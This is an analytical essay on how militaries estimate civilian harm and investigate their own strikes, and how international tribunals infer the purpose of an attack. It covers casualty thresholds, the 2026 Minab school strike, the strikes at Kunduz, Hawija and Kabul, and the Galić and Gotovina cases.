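The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require an estimate for tank guns or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres, so no such worksheet exists for many smaller attacks.

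A more basic limitation is target misidentification, which causes most incidents of collateral damage, according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction. The analyst who estimates the harm only confirms that somebody else has identified the target, so an estimate can be calculated correctly for the wrong building.

It is also unclear how accurate the estimates are for correctly identified targets. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures for Iraq and that the Pentagon never compared predicted deaths with actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to isolate a tool's effect on casualties because so many other things influence them. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said predictions differed from outcomes. Lewis has the better argument,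 because investigators can compare a forecast of ten casualties with what they find at the site, even though it may be hard to show that the software saves lives.

### Casualty thresholds

For years American commanders used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value". If the estimated civilian casualties from a strike exceeded this number, a more senior person had to approve it. Under a 2015 instruction, that person was the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the power.

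Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traced the idea of a threshold to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. He told Defense Daily that a drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people nearby might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. American commanders then wanted numbers agreed in advance, both to limit attacks and to keep lawyers from holding up similar strikes.

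The limit was 30 civilian casualties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, though Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Under a limit of zero, a commander could hit a target such as a machine-gun post with no civilians nearby, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Defense Daily reports that the zero limit was loosened at the end of 2016, but Military Times had already reported a higher tolerance for casualties that April.

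A threshold determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. Four expected casualties could be excessive if the depot had little military value, and 30 might not be if its value were great. Gersten recalled asking for authority to risk 15 casualties and said his superiors approved such requests every time, telling him to use his own judgement. If so, the limit did little to restrain those strikes, though having to ask may have discouraged other strikes.

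The Pentagon dropped the cutoff values in 2018, saying they were not "effective or useful". Senior officials still review the most sensitive targets, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that nobody should decide a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". That is the right legal standard. But Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a cutoff makes commanders discuss civilian deaths before a campaign. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said lower cutoffs led to less harm. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a cutoff of zero prolongs wars and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities. None of them gave figures that settle the matter, but a cutoff at least records how much harm senior leaders were ready to accept.

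### Thresholds and target software in Gaza

In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules just after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Times had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped choose or vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The new rules let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of targets, according to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. In earlier conflicts the limit had been five, and on rare occasions ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. Senior commanders sometimes approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians.

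Israel's figure of 20 is lower than the American limit of 30 in 2003, but the comparison means little unless we know who could apply each limit and against whom. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the Israeli limit applied even to relatively low-level Hamas members. Killing one junior fighter usually brings a small military advantage, so an officer who treated 20 deaths as routinely acceptable would probably have ordered some excessive attacks. Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This suggests that heavy losses were common, though death tolls alone do not prove that a particular strike was excessive.

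The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules, but said that its methods consistently "adhere to the rules of law" and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. A senior officer told the Times that commanders had believed Israel faced an existential threat. This belief may explain why they dropped a policy stricter than the law, but it does not make every junior fighter a more valuable target. Hamas's use of civilian areas makes higher casualty estimates more likely, but Israel still has to weigh those casualties.

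After using up its database of vetted targets, Israel turned to an artificial intelligence system to identify new ones, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024). Israel also began to use mobile-phone activity, instead of detailed surveillance, to estimate how many civilians were present.

A decision-support system like this leaves the decision to a person but can overwhelm the people who check its proposals. If five reviewers each work ten hours a day and the software proposes 100 targets a day, they can spend half an hour on each. If it proposes 1,000, they have three minutes, which is hardly enough to read a target's folder, let alone test the evidence in it. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, conclude that AI already produces targets faster than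 people can validate them. The backlog is not necessarily unlawful if commanders don't attack unchecked targets. If they do attack them, an officer's approval is little evidence that anyone took the feasible steps to verify them.

### The American civilian-harm plan

The United States tried to strengthen these checks with a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, followed by a Defense Department instruction in 2023. The new teams worked with commanders to confirm that targets were military, according to NPR (2026). They also helped compile no-strike lists, pointed out areas with many civilians and suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

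Starting in 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the teams by about 90%. An American official told NPR that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had only one person left working on civilian casualties. Hegseth has complained that "stupid rules of engagement" get in the way of winning. Kumar argues that the cuts may have contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but this remains unproven. Planners reportedly used outdated data for the strike.

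The formal method of estimating harm has survived the cuts. In August 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still listed a five-day course for analysts, based on a July 2024 version of the instruction. But the cuts left fewer people who could notice that a building on a target list was no longer military. Misidentification causes most incidents, so these were probably worse jobs to cut than those of the staff who calculate blast radii.

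### What a clean file shows about intention

If the depot's file records recent photographs of rockets, a clear link to a military objective, the choice of a small bomb with a delayed fuse, an estimate of four casualties by day, and the commander's approval, it is good evidence that the commander aimed at the depot. Someone who wanted to kill the residents would have little reason to choose the bomb and the hour that spared most of them.

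The same file also shows that the commander expected civilian casualties. So although it would help the defence against a charge of attacking civilians, it could help the prosecution prove that the attack was disproportionate if the expected harm was clearly excessive.

The file on a strike can look proper even if an officer had a hidden motive or made dishonest entries. Planners have to show that a target is lawful and serves an objective, but an officer who also hopes the explosion will frighten the neighbours need not write this down. An officer who wanted to hit the apartment block might exaggerate the evidence of rockets next door, and a reviewer who saw only the summary would approve the strike in good faith. To detect this, an investigator would need the original intelligence and the officers' messages to each other.

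Investigators should take similar care when interpreting gaps in the file. A crew that fired at a mortar within two minutes may have had no time to record anything, and using an old photograph is better evidence of carelessness than of a wish to kill civilians. But if planners had a week to prepare and no estimate of civilian harm exists, investigators should ask whether the planners failed to make one or chose not to.

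## How armed forces judge their own strikes afterwards

Armed forces conduct many of the inquiries into their own strikes because they hold the target folders and can question the crews. The investigators seldom consider whether anyone committed a war crime.

### What a military inquiry is for

Under customary law, a State must investigate war crimes that its forces may have committed and, where appropriate, prosecute the suspects. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, American doctrine also requires the armed forces to report and investigate possible violations of the law of war.

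The US military usually investigates its own strikes through a "15-6", named after the army regulation that governs it. A commander appoints an officer to establish the facts and recommend next steps. Dawn's *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* describes it as an administrative probe that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action. Its most immediate use is to help the command learn whether a map was wrong or a radio failed before the next crew repeats the error.

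This purpose affects what investigators ask. Kumar reports that an official said the inquiry into the school strike at Minab would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". Investigators who begin by assuming a mistake will look for its causes, and may never ask whether anybody knew or suspected that the building was a school.

The inquiry also depends heavily on the people whose conduct is in question. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Minab investigators would interview everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. They know things that are not in the files, but they have careers to protect. American military law requires investigators to warn suspects of their right to silence before questioning them. Investigators who treat planners as witnesses to a mistake will therefore probably hear more from them than those who treat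 them as suspects, but will have less reason to challenge what the planners say they intended.

Even if an inquiry finds signs of a crime, prosecutors may struggle to find a suitable charge. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, has no list of war crimes. Kumar quotes the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham, who point out that a soldier who kills a prisoner of war faces the same murder charge as one who kills a spouse in Los Angeles. Murder fits a bad strike even less well, because its definition does not mention military objectives or feasible precautions. Cox, who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, compares charging them as murder or manslaughter to "forcing a square peg through a round hole".

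A US federal war crimes statute covers murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury, but it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence, but not that anyone meant to hit a civilian object. A court-martial could then punish an officer who failed to check a target. However, the conviction would be for neglecting a duty, an offence that also covers a sentry who leaves their post, and would not reflect the deaths.

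### The school at Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the southern province of Hormozgan. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and according to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, in a building that had once been part of the base. Kumar reports that a wall went up between them in 2016. The Washington Post and experts found from satellite images that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school's walls were pink and blue, and its website showed girls in uniform.

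After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved the children to an interior prayer room and called their parents to pick them up. According to Just Security, a second missile then struck that room and a third probably landed close by. Other reports mention only two missiles. In July the Associated Press (2026) listed the number of munitions among the facts that nobody had established.

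The death toll is also disputed. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. American news reports in March gave at least 165, and Kumar gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. The prosecutor's count is probably the best available, because it is the most detailed and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the toll.

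The missiles were almost certainly American. Munitions experts found that fragments in photographs were consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. Video from the same day also showed a Tomahawk hitting the base next door.

### What officials said

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran for the school strike. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the White House press secretary said that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school or civilians. Hegseth also alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. In June, according to NBC News' *Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized*, Trump said, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty." Soon afterwards he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Yet an American official told the Associated Press that the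 military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site of the school.

The denial that anyone deliberately targeted a school could mean either that nobody aimed at the building or that somebody aimed at it without knowing it was a school. The physical evidence supports the second meaning. Satellite images showed at least seven impacts in the compound, including one on the roof of a medical clinic. According to Kumar, some impacts were in the middle of buildings, which is hard to explain if the missiles were aimed at something else and missed.

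The school building was itself the object of attack, because somebody had mistaken it for part of the base, so the deaths were not collateral damage in the legal sense. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. His description makes it sound as if the school was hit incidentally in an attack on the base.

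This distinction matters because protecting the children in the school required someone to check what the building was. A proportionality assessment would not have protected them, since an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied naval facility would have expected few or no civilian casualties. Just Security accepts that such a strike could look proportionate on paper.

### What the investigators reportedly found

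By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated data might have caused the mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still classified the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used this data to create the target coordinates. A person briefed on the preliminary assessment told CBS News that American forces had not intentionally targeted the school.

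Three sources later told CNN that people involved in targeting had also disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noted that the building was a school, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database.

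The role of artificial intelligence is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that people had made the error. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that overreliance on AI had contributed, citing officials involved in the unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which also cites staff cuts, flawed intelligence and outdated images as causes.

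These accounts may describe different stages of the same failure. The classification had been out of date for about a decade, so the error did not require an AI system. But if software assembles a list of targets in minutes from an old database, analysts have less time to notice a playground. Just Security warns that such a tool may have "laundered" the old mistake by giving it a false air of confidence. Software could also have helped prevent the error. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a human reviewer.

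### Where the inquiry stands

Cooper ordered the 15-6 inquiry in March, and a general from outside the chain of command led it. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but an official said that the failures went back years and needed more examination. In July more than 20 senators called for the findings to be released (Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing*, 2026). The same month, CNN reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, which would have examined how the wrong classification went uncorrected.

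In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Sing Tao Daily's *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had not settled on a date. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report, and the House version would require this within 30 days of its completion. That deadline may have little effect if officials can keep describing a finished report as under review.

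Bereaved families have also gone to court in Iran. *‘They never came home’* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes the first civil hearing in Tehran, where survivors testified. Their testimony can establish what happened at the school, but the court has no practical way to obtain the American target folder.

### Mistake, breach or crime

Even on the most favourable legal reading, that the planners made an honest mistake, their trust in a classification ten years out of date is hard to defend as reasonable. The US Law of War Manual requires attackers to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets in good faith, using the information they have at the time. It adds that "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions. But the good faith has to be reasonable, and the school was a fixed building, the planners were preparing the opening strikes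 of a war, and recent images would have shown them the playground.

Just Security concludes that the United States broke the law but that probably nobody committed a war crime. It finds a breach because the school was not a military objective and because the planners did not do everything feasible to verify that it was one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take feasible precautions. The relevant war crime under the Rome Statute, however, is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", and nobody who approved the strike appears to have known that the building was a school.

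Kumar of Human Rights Watch thinks recklessness might make the strike a war crime. More than 100 American experts in international law took a similar position in a joint statement in April 2026. This reading depends on the disputed view that recklessness is enough for a war crime.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. It thought the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the findings covered two strikes that together killed at least 178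 civilians, one on the school and the other on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd.

The mission found that the attackers meant to hit the building, which does not imply that they knew children were inside. Headlines that the United States intentionally targeted a school can therefore mislead. The mission's choice of crime suggests the attackers did not know, since the obvious charge against someone who knowingly bombed a school would be attacking civilians. "Indiscriminate" is an odd label for a missile that hit the building it was sent to, and it applies only because the rule covers any attack that is not directed at a specific *military* objective.

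The evidence for a breach is strong. Whether there was also a crime depends largely on the ignored warnings, which became public only after Kumar and the joint statement had made the case for recklessness. An officer who saw an alert that the information on the building was too old, and skipped the check to save time, would have consciously taken a risk with very little justification. The case for recklessness would be weaker if the software attached the same alert to thousands of targets and officers had learned to click past it.

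The relevant knowledge may also have been divided among several people. The officer who chose the target may never have seen the note from the analyst who knew about the school. A State can be responsible for what its staff collectively failed to do, but a criminal court has to find that an individual defendant had a guilty mind.

Investigators also need to establish when the later missiles were launched. If someone launched them after learning that the first had hit a school, that person's state of mind would be very different from that of the planner who relied on the database. If all of them were already in the air, or flying on a fixed schedule, the later hits are weak evidence of intention, although the planners could still have failed to allow for a reassessment.

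### Kunduz, Hawija and Kabul

Three earlier strikes also led to official inquiries, and in each case the first official account was wrong or seriously incomplete.

| Strike | First official account | What inquiries found | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, Iraq, June 2015 (Dutch) | The defence minister told parliament she knew of no civilian deaths | Bombs on a car-bomb factory set off a huge explosion that killed at least 70 civilians | None |
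| Kunduz, Afghanistan, October 2015 (American) | Possible "collateral damage" to a nearby medical facility | The crew fired at a hospital that they had mistaken for a Taliban-held building | Administrative measures against 16 people, no criminal charges |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, August 2021 (American) | A "righteous strike" on a suspected car bomber | The driver was an aid worker, and the missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children | None |

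The Kunduz strike most resembles the one at Minab. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders had given American forces the coordinates of its hospital, which was on a no-strike list, but the aircraft took off in a hurry without the list loaded. When the aircraft's targeting system pointed to an empty field, the crew looked for a building that matched the description of the intended target, a compound a few hundred metres away. They chose the hospital, and their attack killed 42 people. As at Minab, "collateral damage" was the wrong description, because the crew aimed at the building they hit.

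The American investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Kumar quotes the military's explanation that this was not a war crime because the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The military thus assumed that recklessness is not enough for a war crime, which lawyers dispute, so the investigators did not have to decide whether the crew or its commanders had been reckless.

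The harm at Hawija, by contrast, was incidental. The Dutch pilots identified the bomb factory correctly and hit it. The planners expected no civilian deaths, but they underestimated how much explosive was inside, and the standard American method of estimating harm leaves out secondary explosions. The Dutch government did not publicly accept responsibility until November 2019, after journalists had identified the strike as Dutch. Dutch prosecutors had already reviewed the case and found no reason to bring charges.

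An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former Dutch justice minister, reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike. It criticised the Dutch armed forces for relying too heavily on American intelligence and the ministry for giving parliament incorrect information. The commission looked beyond the aircrew's actions to what the Netherlands should have known before it agreed to the mission and what ministers said afterwards, which a 15-6 inquiry rarely covers.

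During the American withdrawal from Kabul, drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before striking it, because they believed the driver worked for Islamic State. They apparently mistook water containers for explosives. The Pentagon admitted its error less than three weeks later, after The New York Times published evidence that the driver was an aid worker. The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed "execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", but found no violation of the law of war.

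Confirmation bias makes an attacker's sincerity less informative. The operators probably believed they were watching a bomber, and each stop the car made seemed to confirm it. Said found that a child was visible on video about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time. An inquiry that examines only the operators' honesty will clear them, even if a colleague assigned to look for innocent explanations might have stopped the strike.

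### Are the mistakes predictable?

The journalist Azmat Khan obtained the Pentagon's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from its air war against Islamic State. She reported in The New York Times in 2021 that none of the records she received included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Khan and Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, have since argued that such "mistakes" often result from identifiable, predictable failures in the system. According to Kumar, they find evidence that international law would treat these failures as war crimes.

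Past cases support the claim that errors from outdated target data are predictable. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly used an old map. In 2026 planners relied on an old database for the strike at Minab. The Decoder reports that the move to a replacement was running late, so officials already knew that the old database needed replacing.

Cox takes the opposing view, that courts should judge each attacker on the information reasonably available at the time. On this view, a pattern of errors in other strikes does not show that a particular officer acted with a guilty mind.

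Suppose an air force attacks 1,000 targets, each with an independent 1% chance of having been misidentified. It should expect about ten wrong targets, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. The general in charge can therefore be practically certain that the campaign will hit something civilian by mistake, even though each officer who approves a single strike can be 99% confident that the target is correct.

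Foreseeing some mistakes cannot be enough for guilt, because any large campaign with an error rate above zero would then be criminal. It is more important whether the general could feasibly have reduced the rate. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 targets, and a new review of recent images would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. The expected number of wrong targets would fall from ten to one. A general who knows this and skips the review to save a few days has accepted about nine avoidable mistakes.

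Khan and Hathaway are therefore right that calling a strike a mistake does not end the inquiry. The argument that predictable mistakes are war crimes is harder to make. It is most convincing for senior officials who knew about a particular weakness and refused a practical remedy, and much less so for the officer who approved one strike. Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff raise this question about Minab.

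State responsibility is easier to establish. A State can breach its duties to verify targets and take constant care even if no single officer is guilty, so a known flaw that the armed forces left uncorrected is direct evidence of a breach. An inquiry into a single strike is poorly designed to find such a flaw, because its investigators see only one old photograph and one officer who trusted it. To find it, they would have to compare the strike with earlier ones and check whether anyone had carried out the recommendations of previous inquiries.

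## How tribunals infer the purpose of an attack

International tribunals seldom see an attacker's target folders, so they must infer the intended target from other evidence. Suppose a shell hits an apartment block beside a rocket depot, and the commander says he was aiming at the depot. The claim is plausible, because shells often miss. Judges can test it by looking at where his other shells fell, how long the firing lasted, and what he did when he learned that residents had died.

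### Evidence of what an attacker was aiming at

Each kind of evidence can point to an attack on civilians, but each also has innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What might suggest that civilians were the target | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and statements | An order names a town, not the targets in it | The gunners already have a list of targets |
| Pattern and duration of fire | Bullets hit people in water queues and trams for months | Soldiers use the same streets |
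| Distance from military objectives | Shells land far from any barracks or depot | The guns are inaccurate, or the target was a truck that has since left |
| Choice of weapon | The attacker fires unguided rockets into a city | The attacker has nothing more accurate |
| Precautions | Nobody observes where the shells land or corrects the aim | Observers could not get close enough |
| Conduct after the harm is known | The firing continues after protests | The commander does not believe the reports, or cannot control the unit |

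An inaccurate weapon makes it harder to tell what the attacker was aiming at. If a commander fires a crude rocket that might land anywhere within half a kilometre of its target, and it hits an apartment building, the hit is poor evidence that he was aiming at the building. But his decision to fire such a rocket into a residential district is good evidence that he did not much care whom it hit. Evidence that he used an inaccurate weapon therefore helps a prosecutor more where recklessness is enough for a conviction.

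### The only reasonable inference

When the evidence is circumstantial, judges may convict only if guilt is the only reasonable inference from it. If a reasonable innocent explanation is also consistent with the evidence, they must acquit, even if they think the accused is probably guilty. So if a commander says he was aiming at a military depot, he does not have to prove it, because the prosecution has to rule it out.

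Judges should apply this test to the evidence as a whole. Suppose three facts are each four times as likely if the gunners were aiming at the apartments as if they were aiming at the depot. None of them proves much alone, but if they are independent, all three together are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely. If the second and third seem suspicious only because of the first, the figure may be little more than four. Much of the argument over the Gotovina case was about whether the evidence was independent in this sense.

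The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between States, uses a similar test for genocide. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) traces it to the Court's judgments on Bosnia and Croatia, which required "fully conclusive" evidence.

### The sniping and shelling of Sarajevo

General Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 until August 1994. Dragomir Milošević, his chief of staff, then commanded it until the end of the war. Government troops fought from inside the city, so Galić's lawyers could argue that civilians had died from stray bullets, in crossfire or during attacks on military targets.

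The trial judges examined a selection of incidents in detail. For each shooting, they asked how far the victim was from the probable firing position and from the front line, and whether there was fighting or a military post nearby. They also considered how well the marksman could see, and the victim's age, sex, clothing and activity. In July 1993, for example, a bullet killed Munira Zametica as she collected water from a river. That September, a single bullet wounded Nafa Tarić and her eight-year-old daughter as they walked down a street.

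Stray bullets are a poor explanation for a large number of such shootings in clear view and away from any fighting, although one could explain a single case. But the prosecutors had chosen the incidents, so the list alone could not show how often snipers aimed at civilians. The judges therefore relied on residents and UN officers, who described nearly two years of similar attacks across the city on people in trams, at funerals and in their own gardens.

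The judges also considered how Galić's corps responded to complaints. UN officers repeatedly protested to Galić and his staff about civilian casualties, and some witnesses said that the sniping eased after a protest and later resumed. This suggests that the corps could control its snipers, which makes it harder to blame the sniping on undisciplined soldiers.

The shelling was harder to interpret than the sniping because a mortar is much less precise than a rifle. In July 1993 a mortar shell killed more than ten people queuing for water in the suburb of Dobrinja. In February 1994 another killed more than 60 people at the Markale market. UN investigators could not establish which side fired the Markale shell, but two of the three trial judges found that it came from Serb-held territory and that the crew had aimed at the market. The third, Judge Nieto-Navia, disagreed and did not accept that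 prosecutors had proved a campaign against civilians. The majority sentenced Galić to 20 years in prison, and in 2006 the appeals judges increased this to life.

In the Milošević case, the choice of weapon mattered more. Milošević's corps fitted aircraft bombs with rocket motors and launched them from the ground into the city. These "modified air bombs" were powerful but so inaccurate that a crew could only aim them at a general area. The judges treated their use in a city as strong evidence of indifference to civilian lives. The sniping evidence was similar to that against Galić. It included shots at trams on a main road and the killing of Nermin Divović, a seven-year-old boy walking with his mother.

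A pattern can prove that a force attacked civilians without proving who ordered each attack. As Judge Theodor Meron recalled in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), the appeals judges in Dragomir Milošević's case did not think the evidence showed that he had ordered many of the shelling incidents, but they held him responsible as the superior of those who carried them out. They cleared him of responsibility for the second shelling of the Markale market, in August 1995, because he was in Belgrade for medical treatment. They reduced his sentence from 33 years to 29.

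### Gotovina and the 200-metre rule

On 4 August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina, a region that Serb separatists controlled. Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation. In a day and a half, Croatian forces fired at least 900 shells and rockets at Knin, the separatist capital. At least 150 more landed in or near each of two other towns, Benkovac and Gračac, and Croatian forces also shelled a fourth, Obrovac. The trial judges found that at least 20,000 Serb civilians fled the four towns.

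The prosecutors alleged that Croatian leaders had planned to drive the Serbs out and had used artillery to do it. They did not claim that the shells had killed large numbers of people. When Gotovina's lawyers said the prosecution had presented no evidence of civilian casualties in the four towns, the prosecutors replied that this reflected how they had framed the charges. The judges therefore had to decide whether the gunners were aiming at military targets in the towns or at the towns themselves.

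To infer the purpose of the shelling, the trial judges compared where shells had landed with the military targets they could identify. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a lawful target, they assumed that the gunners had aimed at it. If a shell landed farther away, they treated that as evidence of an unlawful attack. In Knin, they found that at least 50 shells had landed 300 to 700 metres from the identified targets.

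In April 2011 the judges convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. They sentenced Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, to 18 years and acquitted a third defendant, Ivan Čermak.

Three witnesses had discussed how accurate the guns were, but none of them gave a figure of 200 metres:

- Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery officer, described a comparable gun firing from 14.5 kilometres. Variations in the gun and shell could move the impact by up to 55 metres in range, and wind, temperature and other outside factors by another 18 to 60 metres each.
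- Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's own artillery chief, gave an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance for a 130-millimetre gun firing from 26 kilometres.
- Andrew Leslie, a UN officer in Knin with long experience of artillery, said a first shot within 400 metres of the target would be acceptable.

According to the extracts in Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, a Red Cross teaching case, the prosecutors defended 200 metres as a generous allowance for the accused. It may have been generous, but the trial judges had not justified the figure that way. All five appeals judges agreed that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt it without evidence or reasons. The trial judges had also applied it to all four towns, although the guns were up to eight kilometres farther from some towns than from others, and to rocket launchers, which the witnesses considered less precise than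 guns.

The appeals judges disagreed about what followed from this error. Meron, Mehmet Güney and Patrick Robinson held that, without a reliable margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. They added that some shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving vehicles. A shell had hit a police car, and tanks and trucks had passed the UN compound on the second day.

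The three judges then found the other evidence too weak to support the convictions. Gotovina's order of 2 August had told his artillery to put the four towns "under artillery fire", but Rajčić testified that this meant targets already identified in the towns. Some artillery reports suggested that crews had fired in the general direction of a town, but others were incomplete or in code. Seven witnesses who had been in Knin described indiscriminate shelling, but the three judges noted that many witnesses to the shelling knew little about artillery and might have mistaken explosions outside the town for ones inside it.

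In November 2012, the appeals judges rejected the finding that the shelling was unlawful and, by three votes to two, acquitted Gotovina and Markač and ordered their release. The trial judges had classed the Serbs' flight as deportation only where they considered the shelling unlawful. They had then inferred a shared criminal plan mainly from the shelling and the deportations, and all the convictions depended on that plan.

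### The dissents and the critics

Judge Carmel Agius agreed that the 200-metre figure had no basis, but thought the convictions should stand. He accused the majority of examining each piece of evidence in isolation and discarding it because it did not prove the case alone. He argued that the witnesses' estimates still stood, and the largest was 400 metres for a first shot. Yet one shell had landed near Knin's cemetery, about 700 metres from the nearest identified target, and others had hit factories in Benkovac at about the same distance. Shells in Gračac had landed near a house about 800 metres away.

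He also found a contradiction in the majority's treatment of the police car. If Croatian gunners could hit a moving car, he asked, how could they miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres? A gun that fires often enough may hit a car by luck, without anyone aiming at it. That possibility weakens his objection, but it also makes the hit hard to use as evidence that the gunners were aiming at vehicles, as the majority did.

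In an equally severe dissent, Judge Fausto Pocar complained that the majority had promised a fresh review of the evidence behind a trial judgment of more than 1,300 pages, but then disposed of the impact evidence in two paragraphs.

Agius's objection is strongest for the three smaller towns. The appeals judges accepted the trial judges' finding that there was no sign of moving military targets in Benkovac, Gračac or Obrovac. The majority could therefore explain the distant shells there only by supposing that the guns were very inaccurate, that something had gone wrong or that the trial judges had overlooked a lawful target. Each is possible, but the majority should have explained why it was a reasonable possibility for a shell that landed 800 metres from the nearest known target.

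Even so, Agius went too far in concluding that no reasonable judge could acquit. The trial judges had said that the number of civilian places deliberately shelled in Knin might "appear limited" compared with the 900 shells fired. They could locate only some of the impacts, so nobody knew what proportion of all the shells had missed military targets.

Lawyers outside the tribunal criticised both judgments. Before the appeal, a group of military-law specialists tried to submit a brief against the trial judges' findings on artillery, but the tribunal refused it. The group objected mainly that the trial judges had judged a commander by where his shells landed rather than by what he knew and planned. One member, Geoffrey Corn, had testified as an expert at the trial. After the acquittal, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic called the case an "omnishambles" and criticised the judges at both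 levels.

### How far honest shots can stray

A simple model shows why the margin of error mattered so much, though its figures are illustrative and nobody presented them at the trial. Suppose that gunners aim every shell at a lawful target and that their misses follow a bell curve with the same spread in all directions. If the standard deviation in each direction is 75 metres, about two-thirds of the shells land no more than 75 metres beyond or short of the target.

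The share of honest shots that land more than 200 metres from the target is then exp(−200²/2σ²). Other distances can replace the 200.

| σ | Beyond 200 metres | Beyond 400 metres | Beyond 700 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 metres | 3% | Less than 1 in a million | Practically none |
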